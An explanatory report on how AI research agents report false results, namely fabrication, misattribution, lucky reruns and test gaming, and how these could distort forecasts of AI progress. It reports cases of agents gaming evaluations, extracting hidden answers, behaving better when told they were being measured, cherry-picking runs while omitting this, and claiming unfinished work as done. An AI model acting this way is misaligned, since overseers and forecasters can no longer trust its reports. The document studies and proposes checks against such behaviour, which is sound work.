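# How fabricated results from AI research agents could distort forecasts of AI progress

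## How AI progress is forecast and where AI agents' results come in

A forecast of AI progress estimates when AI systems will reach some level of ability, such as being able to do all the programming, or all the research, at a company that builds AI. Such forecasts influence politics. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits a single chart of AI capabilities with helping to build support for slowing AI development, including from the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders. Some of the data behind the forecasts now comes from AI systems, which run experiments, help to grade tests and write up findings. These systems sometimes report results they did not obtain. It is not yet known whether those false results distort the forecasts, and nobody has traced an error in a published forecast to one.

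### AI research agents

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans and runs experiments and reports the results with little human help. It consists of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to tools that let it write and run code, read files and search the literature. If asked whether a change to a training recipe makes a small model learn faster, an agent will write the code for the comparison, run it, read the output, fix errors, rerun it, and write a summary or a full paper. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it chooses the next step itself. A chatbot that a person prompts at every turn doesn't qualify, because the person is still running the experiment.

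The write-up is the weak point because the same language model writes the agent's summary, and nothing in the system forces that summary to match what the code returned. Ding and colleagues warn that a finished manuscript may rest on a weak baseline (a comparison too easy to beat), a run that nobody can reproduce, an invented citation, or the best of many attempts. Of the 24 working systems they examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run.

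### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to measure ability, plot it against time and extend the line. Most of the difficulty is in the measuring. Forecasters usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, estimates that a benchmark stays useful for one to three years, after which the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. A trend over many years therefore needs a scale that outlasts any one test, and forecasters mostly use two such scales.

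One is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the work starts with people: METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do each task against the clock, and averages the times of those who succeed. The AI then attempts the same tasks, six times each. It usually succeeds on the short ones and usually fails on the long ones, so METR can draw a smooth curve of success against human time and read off the point where the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-4, released in 2023, that point is about four minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, it is about twelve hours. (How long the AI itself takes is irrelevant; it is typically several times faster than the human.)

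The number is less certain than it appears on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian count 228 tasks in the set, and for 29% of them METR had no valid human timing and used an expert's figure instead. METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable because the set had too few tasks that long. It used a larger set in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks, with estimated human times, and more open-ended ones.

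The other scale is a capability index, which gives each model one score estimated from its results on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. Its statistical method comes from school testing. When pupils have taken different sets of exams, with enough exams in common to allow comparisons, the method estimates each pupil's ability and each exam's difficulty together, because a good mark on a hard exam is stronger evidence of ability than a good mark on an easy one. Epoch AI treats models as the pupils and benchmarks as the exams. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The only inputs are benchmark scores, some from Epoch AI's own test runs and some reported by outside sources.

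Once progress is measured on a scale, forecasters choose a curve to extend the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidates to early data, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and checked which best predicted later data. It found that progress on three of four measures, including the ECI and the time horizon, sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, written when the best model had a time horizon of twelve hours, extended that trend and projected that AI would complete tasks lasting a week in 2028, a month in 2029 and a year in 2031.

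### Modelling how AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters who extend a trend line assume that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at the same rate. That assumption looks doubtful if AI systems are starting to do the research. Some forecasters therefore explicitly model a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI sooner. Two factors limit this speedup, because good ideas become harder to find and experiments have to wait for limited computing power.

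The most detailed public model of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the model starts with coding. It takes METR's chart, adds a guess about which time horizon would amount to replacing a company's whole programming staff, and estimates when AI will get there, allowing for the speed-up along the way. It then models "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions and at picking and interpreting experiments, until AI matches the best human researcher. After that, AI improves AI without human researchers. The group says that data support only some of the settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses. These guesses strongly affect the forecast. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the setting that controls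 whether the time horizon's doublings get faster could by itself move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

Partly for this reason, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two anchors to the model, revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies).

### Expert judgement

Forecasts can also come from surveys of people who know the field, but the answers are unstable. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, and whose answers shifted with the wording of the question. Individual forecasters who publish their reasoning are more informative, and they usually start from a charted trend. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would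 reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She extended METR's trend to just under 20 hours and added some for a possible recent speed-up. By March, after Opus 4.6 was measured at around twelve hours, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative.

So the three methods are less independent than they look. The model takes the trend as an input and relies heavily on judgement, and the experts have seen the trend. When the methods agree, that is partly because they share inputs, and an error in a shared input would affect all three.

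### Five routes from an agent to a forecast

A false result is any reported result that the work done does not support, whatever the cause or intent. False results reach forecasts most directly through scores that an agent earned by gaming the test, which means exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. METR (2026) found such gaming in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would grade it, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the gamed runs as failures and above 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and METR endorsed neither figure. METR noticed the gaming in this case, but when nobody notices a gamed run, it is counted as a success in the curve.

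Agents can also corrupt the score on a test they didn't take, if they helped to build, debug or grade it. METR uses language models, along with keyword searches and manual checks, to flag runs that may involve gaming, which human reviewers then judge. If the language model wrongly passes a run and the other checks miss it too, the run never reaches the reviewers. Agents play a smaller part in building tests. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America, although METR rates the newest models as "borderline above the bar" at this work, against "clearly below" a year earlier. AI plays a larger part in analysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-examined METR's data with code that AI wrote almost entirely, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.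 The use of AI is no reason to doubt this finding, but it means that a published claim about the trend already depends on AI-written code.

Research findings that an agent writes up itself could also affect forecasts. In its documentation for GPT-5.6, which Research & Development World quotes, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results." In a hypothetical case, an agent reports that a new training method needs half the computing power, without having run the comparison. The company believes the report, its staff talk about how quickly methods are improving, and a forecaster who hears them raises the assumed rate of software progress.

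Companies' internal figures on AI speed-up are a fourth and growing route for agents' results to enter forecasts. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, observe that the existing data are mainly benchmarks, which may not reflect how far companies have automated their research, so forecasters welcome any data from inside companies. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed its staff about how much AI sped up their coding, and the average answer was a factor of four. Lifland and colleagues used that survey as evidence but noted that employees probably overestimate the speed-up. An agent's false result could enter these figures if an employee believes its report that a job is finished and, in good faith, counts the hours saved on the whole job, including the part the agent never did.

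Outside assessors share some of this dependence. When METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher at Anthropic. METR had far deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), this included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses of AI speed-up and staff interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other forecasters can use the conclusion but cannot check it. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) name the assessment as the biggest single reason they now expect AI that can replace a company's entire research staff in 2027.

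Finally, any of these can shape an expert's general impression. In spring 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut one of the forecasting model's requirements for full coding automation, a time horizon at 80% reliability, from three years to one. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the "impressiveness" of Opus 4.6 as the reason. The judgement may well have been sound, but an impression is the hardest input to correct. If a benchmark score turns out to be false, Epoch can delete it and recompute the index in an afternoon, but nobody can say how much of an expert's impression of an AI model came from that score, how much from a colleague's story and how much from using the model.

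### The worry as an argument

AI agents' results can reach forecasts by these routes, but that does not show that many do. The worry is that false results have inflated the evidence, leading forecasts to place AI milestones too early. This worry depends on five premises, each of which could be false.

1. AI research agents report false results at a material rate. The alternative is that they do so mainly in tests designed to provoke it, and rarely in the work that forecasts draw on.
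2. The errors lean upward instead of cancelling out. Some certainly point down: a bug can ruin a good result as easily as it can flatter a bad one, and METR's practice of scoring a gamed run as a failure will understate a model that could have done the task honestly. Without this premise false results make forecasts noisier, but do not make them too early.
3. Ordinary checks miss many of the false results. Perhaps they catch nearly all the ones large enough to matter, or perhaps a false finding collapses as soon as a colleague tries to build on it.
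4. The false results reach inputs that carry weight. A forecast anchored to revenue, for instance, depends on what customers pay, and an agent's lab report has little direct influence on that.
5. Forecasters do not discount enough. They do discount: Kokotajlo took present coding uplift to be a factor of two when the Anthropic survey gave four, and Eli Lifland moved his 2025 median for full coding automation about a year and a half later than his model's output, mostly to allow for the model's unknown mistakes and for shortages of data. They might even overdo it, and then the forecasts would come out too late.

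All five are matters of degree, and they multiply together. A modest error rate with weak checks could do more damage than a high error rate with reviewers who catch nearly everything.

A forecast can also be too high when every score in it is honest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projections from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the projected length of task that AI can complete is 33 times what OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times what Google sees. Naam's explanation is that real work is messier than test tasks, which doesn't require any false results. A forecast that is too high is therefore poor evidence of fabrication, and establishing the five premises requires examining the agents' results directly.

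## The ways a reported result can be false

Suppose an AI research agent reports that a small model reaches 71.4% accuracy with a new training recipe and 70% with the old one, but the agent's work does not support this. The report could have gone wrong in at least five ways, and a check that catches one may miss the others.

### Five kinds of false result

An agent may report a number that no experiment produced, such as writing 71.4% when the run crashed or never started. This is fabrication, and an auditor can look for it by searching the agent's files for the number or for any trace of the experiment. People who fabricate results nearly always do so deliberately, but a language model can do it without any plan to deceive. It writes by continuing a text plausibly, and a percentage is a plausible continuation of "the new recipe reached".

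Misattribution means reporting a real number as if it came from a different experiment, metric or run. For example, a model may have scored 71.4%, but with an old recipe or on another dataset. An auditor who searches for the number will find it, so they also have to check which run produced it. A copying error or an undisclosed shortcut can cause misattribution. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that do research and write papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They secretly flipped up to 30% of the answers in the data they gave the systems, which limited the score an honest method could expect. One Agent Laboratory run reported 71% when the limit was 70%, and its code showed that it had used only part of the data. In another run, the system generated its own dataset and noted in the logs that this would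 be faster. Neither run's paper disclosed the change, so readers would have assumed both scores came from the full original data.

In selective reporting, the agent runs the new recipe many times and reports the best run without saying so. The number is real and belongs to the right recipe, so tracing it turns up nothing wrong, and an auditor needs a record of all the runs, including the discarded ones. This selection can be built into the software, so it can happen without any intent to hide the failures. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and then reversed the test scores so that the weakest candidate appeared to do best on the test. The internal scoring of both systems they tested favoured candidates with high test scores, even when their training and validation results were poor. Researchers are supposed to look at test scores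 once, at the end. A system that uses them to decide what to publish will publish lucky results.

Selection can also happen before any experiment is run. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best known score on each of 20 test sets, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when it could not see the scores.

Test gaming produces a real score on the right test by exploiting a flaw in it. For example, the agent's program might read the file of correct answers. The paper then agrees with the logs, so detecting the problem requires reading the code or repeating the test with the flaw fixed. Training that rewards high scores could produce this behaviour without anything resembling a decision, but some of it is hard to describe that way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task with an obvious loophole and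 added one line at the top, stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Some runs combined two kinds of false result. Fable 5.2 gamed the task, then described its solution with numbers that differed from the ones in its code. Its account made these runs look innocent, so peralice at first suspected a bug in the automatic grader that had flagged them.

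The remaining way a result can be false is honest error, such as a bug that counts some answers twice, which is common in human research. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) points to two tools that find such errors in psychology papers. Statcheck recomputes p-values (a standard measure of how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect) from a paper's other statistics. When its makers ran it on some 250,000 p-values, about half the papers contained at least one that did not match the paper's other statistics. The GRIM test flags averages that are impossible for the number of people in the study. For example, whole-number answers from ten people cannot average 3.47. Both tools need only the paper, but they find only numbers that contradict each other. If a bug produces wrong numbers that are consistent, someone has to read the code or write it again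 to find the error.

Most of these checks need more than the finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model audit papers for such flaws. Its accuracy was 51%, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested whether "fabrication", the word commentators tend to use, accurately describes agents' integrity failures. They used the public files of *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote papers on fifteen open research problems, mostly in physics, chemistry and materials science. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra had graded each of the 135 papers four times against a checklist. The researchers merged the repeated grades into 2,376 verdicts on individual integrity criteria, 469 of which were failures.

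Agents failed most often on the criteria that compare the paper with the work. They failed 52% of the checks that the method in the paper matches the code, and 38% of the checks that reported numbers trace back to recorded results. In a typical failure, an agent writes that it trained for 400 epochs (passes through the data) when its logs show 320, or that it ran ten repeats when it ran nine. The judge found hard-coded results in only 1% of the checks for them, and selective reporting in 5%. Selective reporting may well be more common than that, because a judge can notice discarded runs only if the agent left files from them.

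Because a failed criterion does not show where a wrong number came from, the researchers traced 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 came from the right result, 47 appeared in the files only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic, and six had no source at all. So 89% of the 53 unsupported numbers were real values in the wrong place. The researchers had deliberately oversampled the numbers that were easiest to trace, and after correcting for that, they put the share at 81%.

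In one mix-up, an agent credited its own method with a fidelity of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline it was supposed to beat. Others reported a standard deviation as a mean, or a single run as the average of several. One paper reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, and the only match for that number was a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Even the six numbers without a source are not proven fabrications, since some came from earlier literature and the agents may have calculated others while writing without saving them.

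The four-in-five figure may still overstate misattribution. When the researchers shifted reported numbers slightly to make them wrong, 88% of the shifted values still matched something in the agent's files. An invented number would usually match something too, and an annotator could easily count it as misattributed. The 1.57 seconds may be an example. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe only a few of the matches as unrelated, which suggests that most are real mix-ups. But a single project's files contain so many similar quantities that a coincidental match can also look like a mix-up.

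Both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled, after the first annotator corrected four labels that broke the written rules. Only some of the fifteen problems concerned machine learning, so the split might differ in the AI research that matters most to forecasters.

### Checking where a number came from

The obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for every number in the paper. In the researchers' two samples, 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed this check. Misattributed numbers pass because they are, by definition, in the files. Invented numbers often pass by chance, because there are only about a thousand three-decimal numbers between 0 and 1. If an agent's files hold 2,000 results spread evenly over that range, a number picked at random has an 86% chance of matching at least one.

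Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around each number. It works in four steps.

1. It extracts each number from the paper together with its context, which is the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. It finds every entry in the agent's result files that rounds to the same number, and collects the words attached to that entry, such as its label and the name of the file. It ignores text written for readers, because a number in the agent's own prose is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
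3. It scores each match by the words that the two contexts share. The score is the number of shared words divided by the square root of (words in either context × words in the paper's context), so an entry with a long, generic description gains little from overlapping with everything.
4. It repeats the scoring for ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one. It certifies the number only if the best score is at least 0.12 and beats the score of every decoy.

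In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The checker found the value 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored the match at 0.38, and certified the number. Another agent reported 0.1000 for an encoder. That value appears 24 times in its files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11, so the checker did not certify it. Annotators who had not seen the checker's verdicts also judged the first number sound and the second misattributed.

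The word comparison and the decoys guard against different errors. Adding the word comparison raised the share of accepted numbers that were sound from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoys did not raise that share further among the hand-labelled numbers, but it cut the share of deliberately false values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%, so the decoys would matter most if an agent made up numbers.

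Of the 85 hand-labelled numbers that the checker certified, 78 were sound (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). A certificate is therefore good evidence that the number belongs to the result the paper describes, although the experiment itself may still be flawed. In a typical set of 100 numbers, the checker would certify only 23. Going by the researchers' held-out sample, about 44 of the other 77 would also be sound, so a reader who took "not verified" to mean "false" would be wrong more often than right. The checker misses some sound numbers because a sentence that lists several results dilutes the overlap in words, or because a vaguely labelled log line outscores the true source.

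A language model recognises more of the sound numbers than the checker does, but it also accepts more of the unsupported ones. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence that the annotators had seen, it recognised 95% of the sound numbers. It also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted seven. It accepted none of the six that had no source. So a capable model reviewing another model's paper may be good at noticing that a number has no source and much worse at noticing that it belongs to something else. On the labelled numbers not used for tuning, the two methods agreed on 52 and were right about 51 of them, which suggests using both.

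The researchers then ran the checker on 99 of the papers. It certified 76% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and 63% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. One of the seven was Opus 5.5, which the benchmark's judge had rated almost as highly as Sol. The judge examined only two or three number criteria per paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 gets its headline numbers right while much of the rest is hard to trace, but they did not label enough of its numbers to confirm this. If they are right, a forecaster who uses only a paper's headline number is less likely to be misled than one who relies on the details.

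GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and a contestant in this benchmark, and it came first. To see how much the grading depended on the judge, the researchers had Opus 5.5, also a contestant, regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and checklist but different surrounding software. The two judges agreed on whether a paper passed the integrity check for 22 of the 30. Opus 5.5 passed 12 papers and Astra passed six. Both ranked OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight ones last, so any bias in Astra's grading is unlikely to explain the order of the three groups. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but with 30 papers that could be chance. An absolute failure rate from a single AI judge should therefore carry little weight until another judge has reproduced it.

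### The best of many runs

A checker of this kind can't detect selective reporting, because every number has the right source. Training a model involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs of the same recipe give slightly different scores, and reporting only the best run inflates the result. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of n runs is expected to exceed the average by n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx standard deviations, where φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a single run scores less than x standard deviations above the average.

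| Runs | Expected excess of the best run over the average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

Suppose the new recipe in the opening example has no effect, so its runs average 70% like the old one's, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of eight runs would still score 71.4% on average. The gain from picking the best run grows slowly after the first few runs, so an agent can get most of it without enormous resources. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Snapshots from a single training run resemble each other, so picking the best of them gains less.

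The expected excess also depends on how the agent picks which runs to report. If it tests ten runs on four datasets and reports the best run separately for each dataset, the expected excess is 1.54 standard deviations. If it reports the one run with the best average, the expected excess in that average is 0.77 standard deviations, because luck partly cancels across datasets (assuming that luck on one dataset is unrelated to luck on another).

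The remedy is to run the chosen method several more times and report the average. Prime Intellect, an AI company, adopted this after models abused the number of samples to pass a statistical test. Its agents compete to train a small language model quickly to a loss of 3.28 (loss measures prediction error, so lower is better). A fixed program accepts a claim only if the mean of eight runs is below 3.27859. A method with no real advantage would pass about one time in a thousand. Those odds imply that single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.0013, so the best of ten runs of such a method would typically reach 3.278 and look like a success. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest in image recognition that scores each solution on 200 runs.

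### InnovationEval

The clearest documented case of this selection comes from InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can make a machine learning discovery by itself. Owen and Bye (2026) summarise the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two agents that had never seen the SDPO paper, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

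Neither agent came close to matching SDPO. When they struggled to make progress, both reran nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. The transcripts show that both recognised this would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the metrics, while Sol's left them out entirely. Both agents also described their techniques at length, although the techniques did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on. The write-ups misled by what they left out, although Owen and Bye conclude that they "weren't directly untrue".

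Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline, but it also made training much slower. When the evaluators compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. That drop includes a correction for speed, so lucky reruns don't explain all of it. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Newer models did better on the task, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Its claim to novelty was false, but checking the numbers would not reveal this because the score was real.

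### Whether this counts as fabrication

There is a good case that Fable 5 and Sol did not fabricate anything. They ran the experiments and measured the scores, and an auditor would find no invented numbers in their files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues object to the word "fabrication" because they treat it as a matter of intent, which calls for detection and punishment. Badly kept records, they argue, call for better tools, such as software that inserts each number into the paper directly from the results file. For lucky reruns, the useful tool is a complete log of runs, followed by a fresh repeat of the winning run. Owen and Bye also leave open whether the agents were cheating on purpose, confused or incoherent.

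The case for calling the reruns fabrication is that the agents wanted readers to believe, or at least any reader would believe, that a new technique improves training, when no experiment had shown that. Fable 5's technique did nothing, and its write-up could report an improvement only because the agent had thrown away the runs that didn't show one. By that standard, the reruns are worse than most misattribution. An agent that copies a number from the wrong row has written a false sentence, possibly by accident, while these agents avoided false sentences but misled their readers after noting in their own reasoning that the scores would be inflated.

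The narrower answer is better for auditing, because an auditor who sees the label "selective reporting" knows to ask for the discarded runs. The broader one is useful for deciding how far to trust an agent's next report. Accidental mix-ups should become rarer with better record-keeping. An agent that knowingly inflates results may instead adapt to whatever its checkers look at, much as Fable 5.2 cheated less when a line of text said the task was measuring its behaviour.

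## How often AI research agents report false results and how many are caught

Studies of AI agents have found rates of false reports from 0.1% to 100%. The lowest figure comes from ordinary programming sessions at one research lab, and the highest from eight small machine learning tasks in which the agent did not have to keep records. Some researchers counted papers with at least one flaw, some counted individual numbers, and some counted only the worst cases. A forecaster needs to know what each study measured before applying its rate to the results behind a forecast.

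### Rates in research tasks

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains 201 open-ended research tasks from workshops at machine learning conferences. Six language models proposed ideas for every task, but the researchers tested only one agent, Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on carrying out experiments, and used only ten of the tasks. In eight of the ten, the agent reported results from synthetic or placeholder data instead of from the experiment it described. The abstract gives this as 80%, but with ten runs the 95% confidence interval is 44% to 97%.

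The fabrication often followed a failure. When the code crashed or software was missing, the agent generated plausible results and went on to the write-up, even when its instructions told it not to fabricate. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had learned to prioritize output that looked complete.

A false-report rate of 100% can come mostly from missing records. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Ruiying Chen (2025) gave an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight short machine learning tasks, once each. The agent reported success on all eight, but Chen could verify none. Chen counted a task as verified only if MLflow, a program that records experiments, contained a finished run and its output files, and this version of the agent did not have to use MLflow. Some of the eight experiments may therefore have worked, although the lack of evidence is a real problem for anyone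 auditing the agent.

Chen then required logging and checked each claim against the log. Chen still counts two of the eight tasks as false, although the check blocked both. When Chen added a check on the agent's plan before it ran anything, seven tasks passed and the plan check stopped the eighth. Chen argues that one run per task is enough, because a record either exists or doesn't. That holds for a single run, but the same agent might keep records on one attempt and not on the next.

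*FABSCORE*, by Chen, Zhao and colleagues, gives the most detailed counts. Their group overlaps with the MLR-Bench team. Their tool, FabScore, uses a coding agent to check a paper in four stages.

1. It lists every number in the paper's tables and results sections, and every figure, as a separate claim.
2. It compares each claim with the code and any saved output.
3. If reading doesn't settle a claim, it runs the code.
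4. It marks the claim as verified, unverifiable or fabricated, and in the last case notes whether the mismatch lies in the data, the experiment or the reported result.

FabScore checked 6,978 claims from 144 AI-written papers. It verified 50%, marked 21% as fabricated and could not settle the other 29%. Excluding the unsettled claims, the fabricated share is 30%.

"Fabricated" here covers any mismatch between the paper and the code. Mismatches in the experiment are by far the most common type, and 24% of them are formulas or metrics that the agent programmed wrongly. Many of those are probably honest errors. Two of the causes on the researchers' list come closer to inventing a result: using hard-coded or simulated values in place of part of an experiment, and using mock data in place of a real dataset. By the study's percentages, those two account for about 590 claims, or 8% of the total.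 In one of these cases, a paper reported that an AI system succeeded in 85.5% of trials, but the code had set the success rate to 0.85 and added random noise.

The rates differed widely between research systems. FabScore marked 0.4% of claims from FARS (2026) as fabricated, compared with just under 14% from AI Scientist (2024) and more than half from MLR-Agent (2025). It also covered 54 submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI as the main author. People had helped to produce these papers, but 70% still contained at least one fabrication.

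Newer models did better on a harder test, but most of their papers still failed. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test. Alfaqeeh and colleagues used files from this benchmark to show that most unsupported numbers are real values in the wrong place. Ten scientists, most of them at US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and specified what a good follow-up would have to achieve. The agents knew all the rules in advance, including that every number must trace to a log. They had no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times if their work was incomplete.

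Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, and none met all of the scientists' requirements. The 21 that passed the check came from three of the nine agents: GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. Ninety papers described a method that didn't match the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the agent's own records, and 68 claimed work that the agent had never done.

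### Rates in everyday coding and in tests of cheating

Rates in everyday programming are much lower. For Transluce, a lab that studies how AI systems behave, Zhang (2026, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*) analysed about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 1% of them, the agent severely oversold its work, leading the user to think it was more complete or better checked than the agent's own record showed. The rate was 1.8% in sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and 0.1% in sessions from Transluce's own work. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then told the user that it had converted the tests.

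These figures count only severe overselling, meaning overselling that was flagrant or had serious consequences. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a written rubric, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every severe verdict to remove false alarms. In a severe example from the rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an agent asked a user sixteen questions, received sixteen blank replies because of a broken tool, and wrote up a dozen specific decisions as the user's own. The rubric also gives an example of overselling that is not severe, in which an agent listed a menu link as "verified working" on a page it could not open. Zhang also found it hard to detect agents that misled by omission, as both agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval did.

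Agents also cheat in formal tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models' hacking ability without prompting them to cheat, and counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules banned. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models broke the rules and that, when asked afterwards, they described this as wrong less than half the time. The Institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model that screened the runs may have missed some cheating.

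A cheating rate measures how often agents game tests. The rate of false reports could be lower, because an agent that games a test might still admit it in its report. It could also be higher, because an agent can misreport work it did honestly.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Work | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EviBound (Chen) | 8 short machine learning tasks | Success claimed, no record found | 100% of tasks |
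| Into the Unknown (Lee and colleagues) | 135 papers on open scientific problems | At least one failed integrity criterion | 84% of papers |
| MLR-Bench (Chen and colleagues) | 10 open-ended machine learning projects | Synthetic or placeholder results | 80% of projects |
| FabScore (Chen and colleagues) | 144 AI-written papers | A claim that doesn't match the code or logs | 21% of claims |
| Transluce (Zhang) | About 8,600 coding sessions | Severe overselling | About 1% of sessions |

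Part of the gap arises because a paper contains many claims, so a moderate error rate per claim becomes a high rate per paper. In the Agents4Science submissions, FabScore marked 27% of claims as fabricated, but 70% of papers had at least one such claim. *Into the Unknown* checks each paper against about 18 integrity criteria and counts it as clean only if it passes them all. If an agent passed each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 15% of its papers (0.9¹⁸) would be clean. Opus 5.5 passed 90% of its criteria, but 27% of its papers were clean because its failures were somewhat concentrated in the same papers.

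The weaker agents did poorly even under looser grading. When Lee and colleagues lowered the passing threshold to 90% of the criteria, the number of passing papers rose from 21 to 31, but all 31 came from the same three agents. The other six agents met only 54% to 67% of their criteria on average, which is too low to pass at any reasonable threshold.

Reported rates also depend on definitions. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) counts it as fabrication if an agent picks datasets likely to give high scores without arguing that they are representative, though many people would call that poor method. Zhang's standard for severity is at the opposite extreme, so high that an agent could fail most of the criteria in *Into the Unknown* without meeting it.

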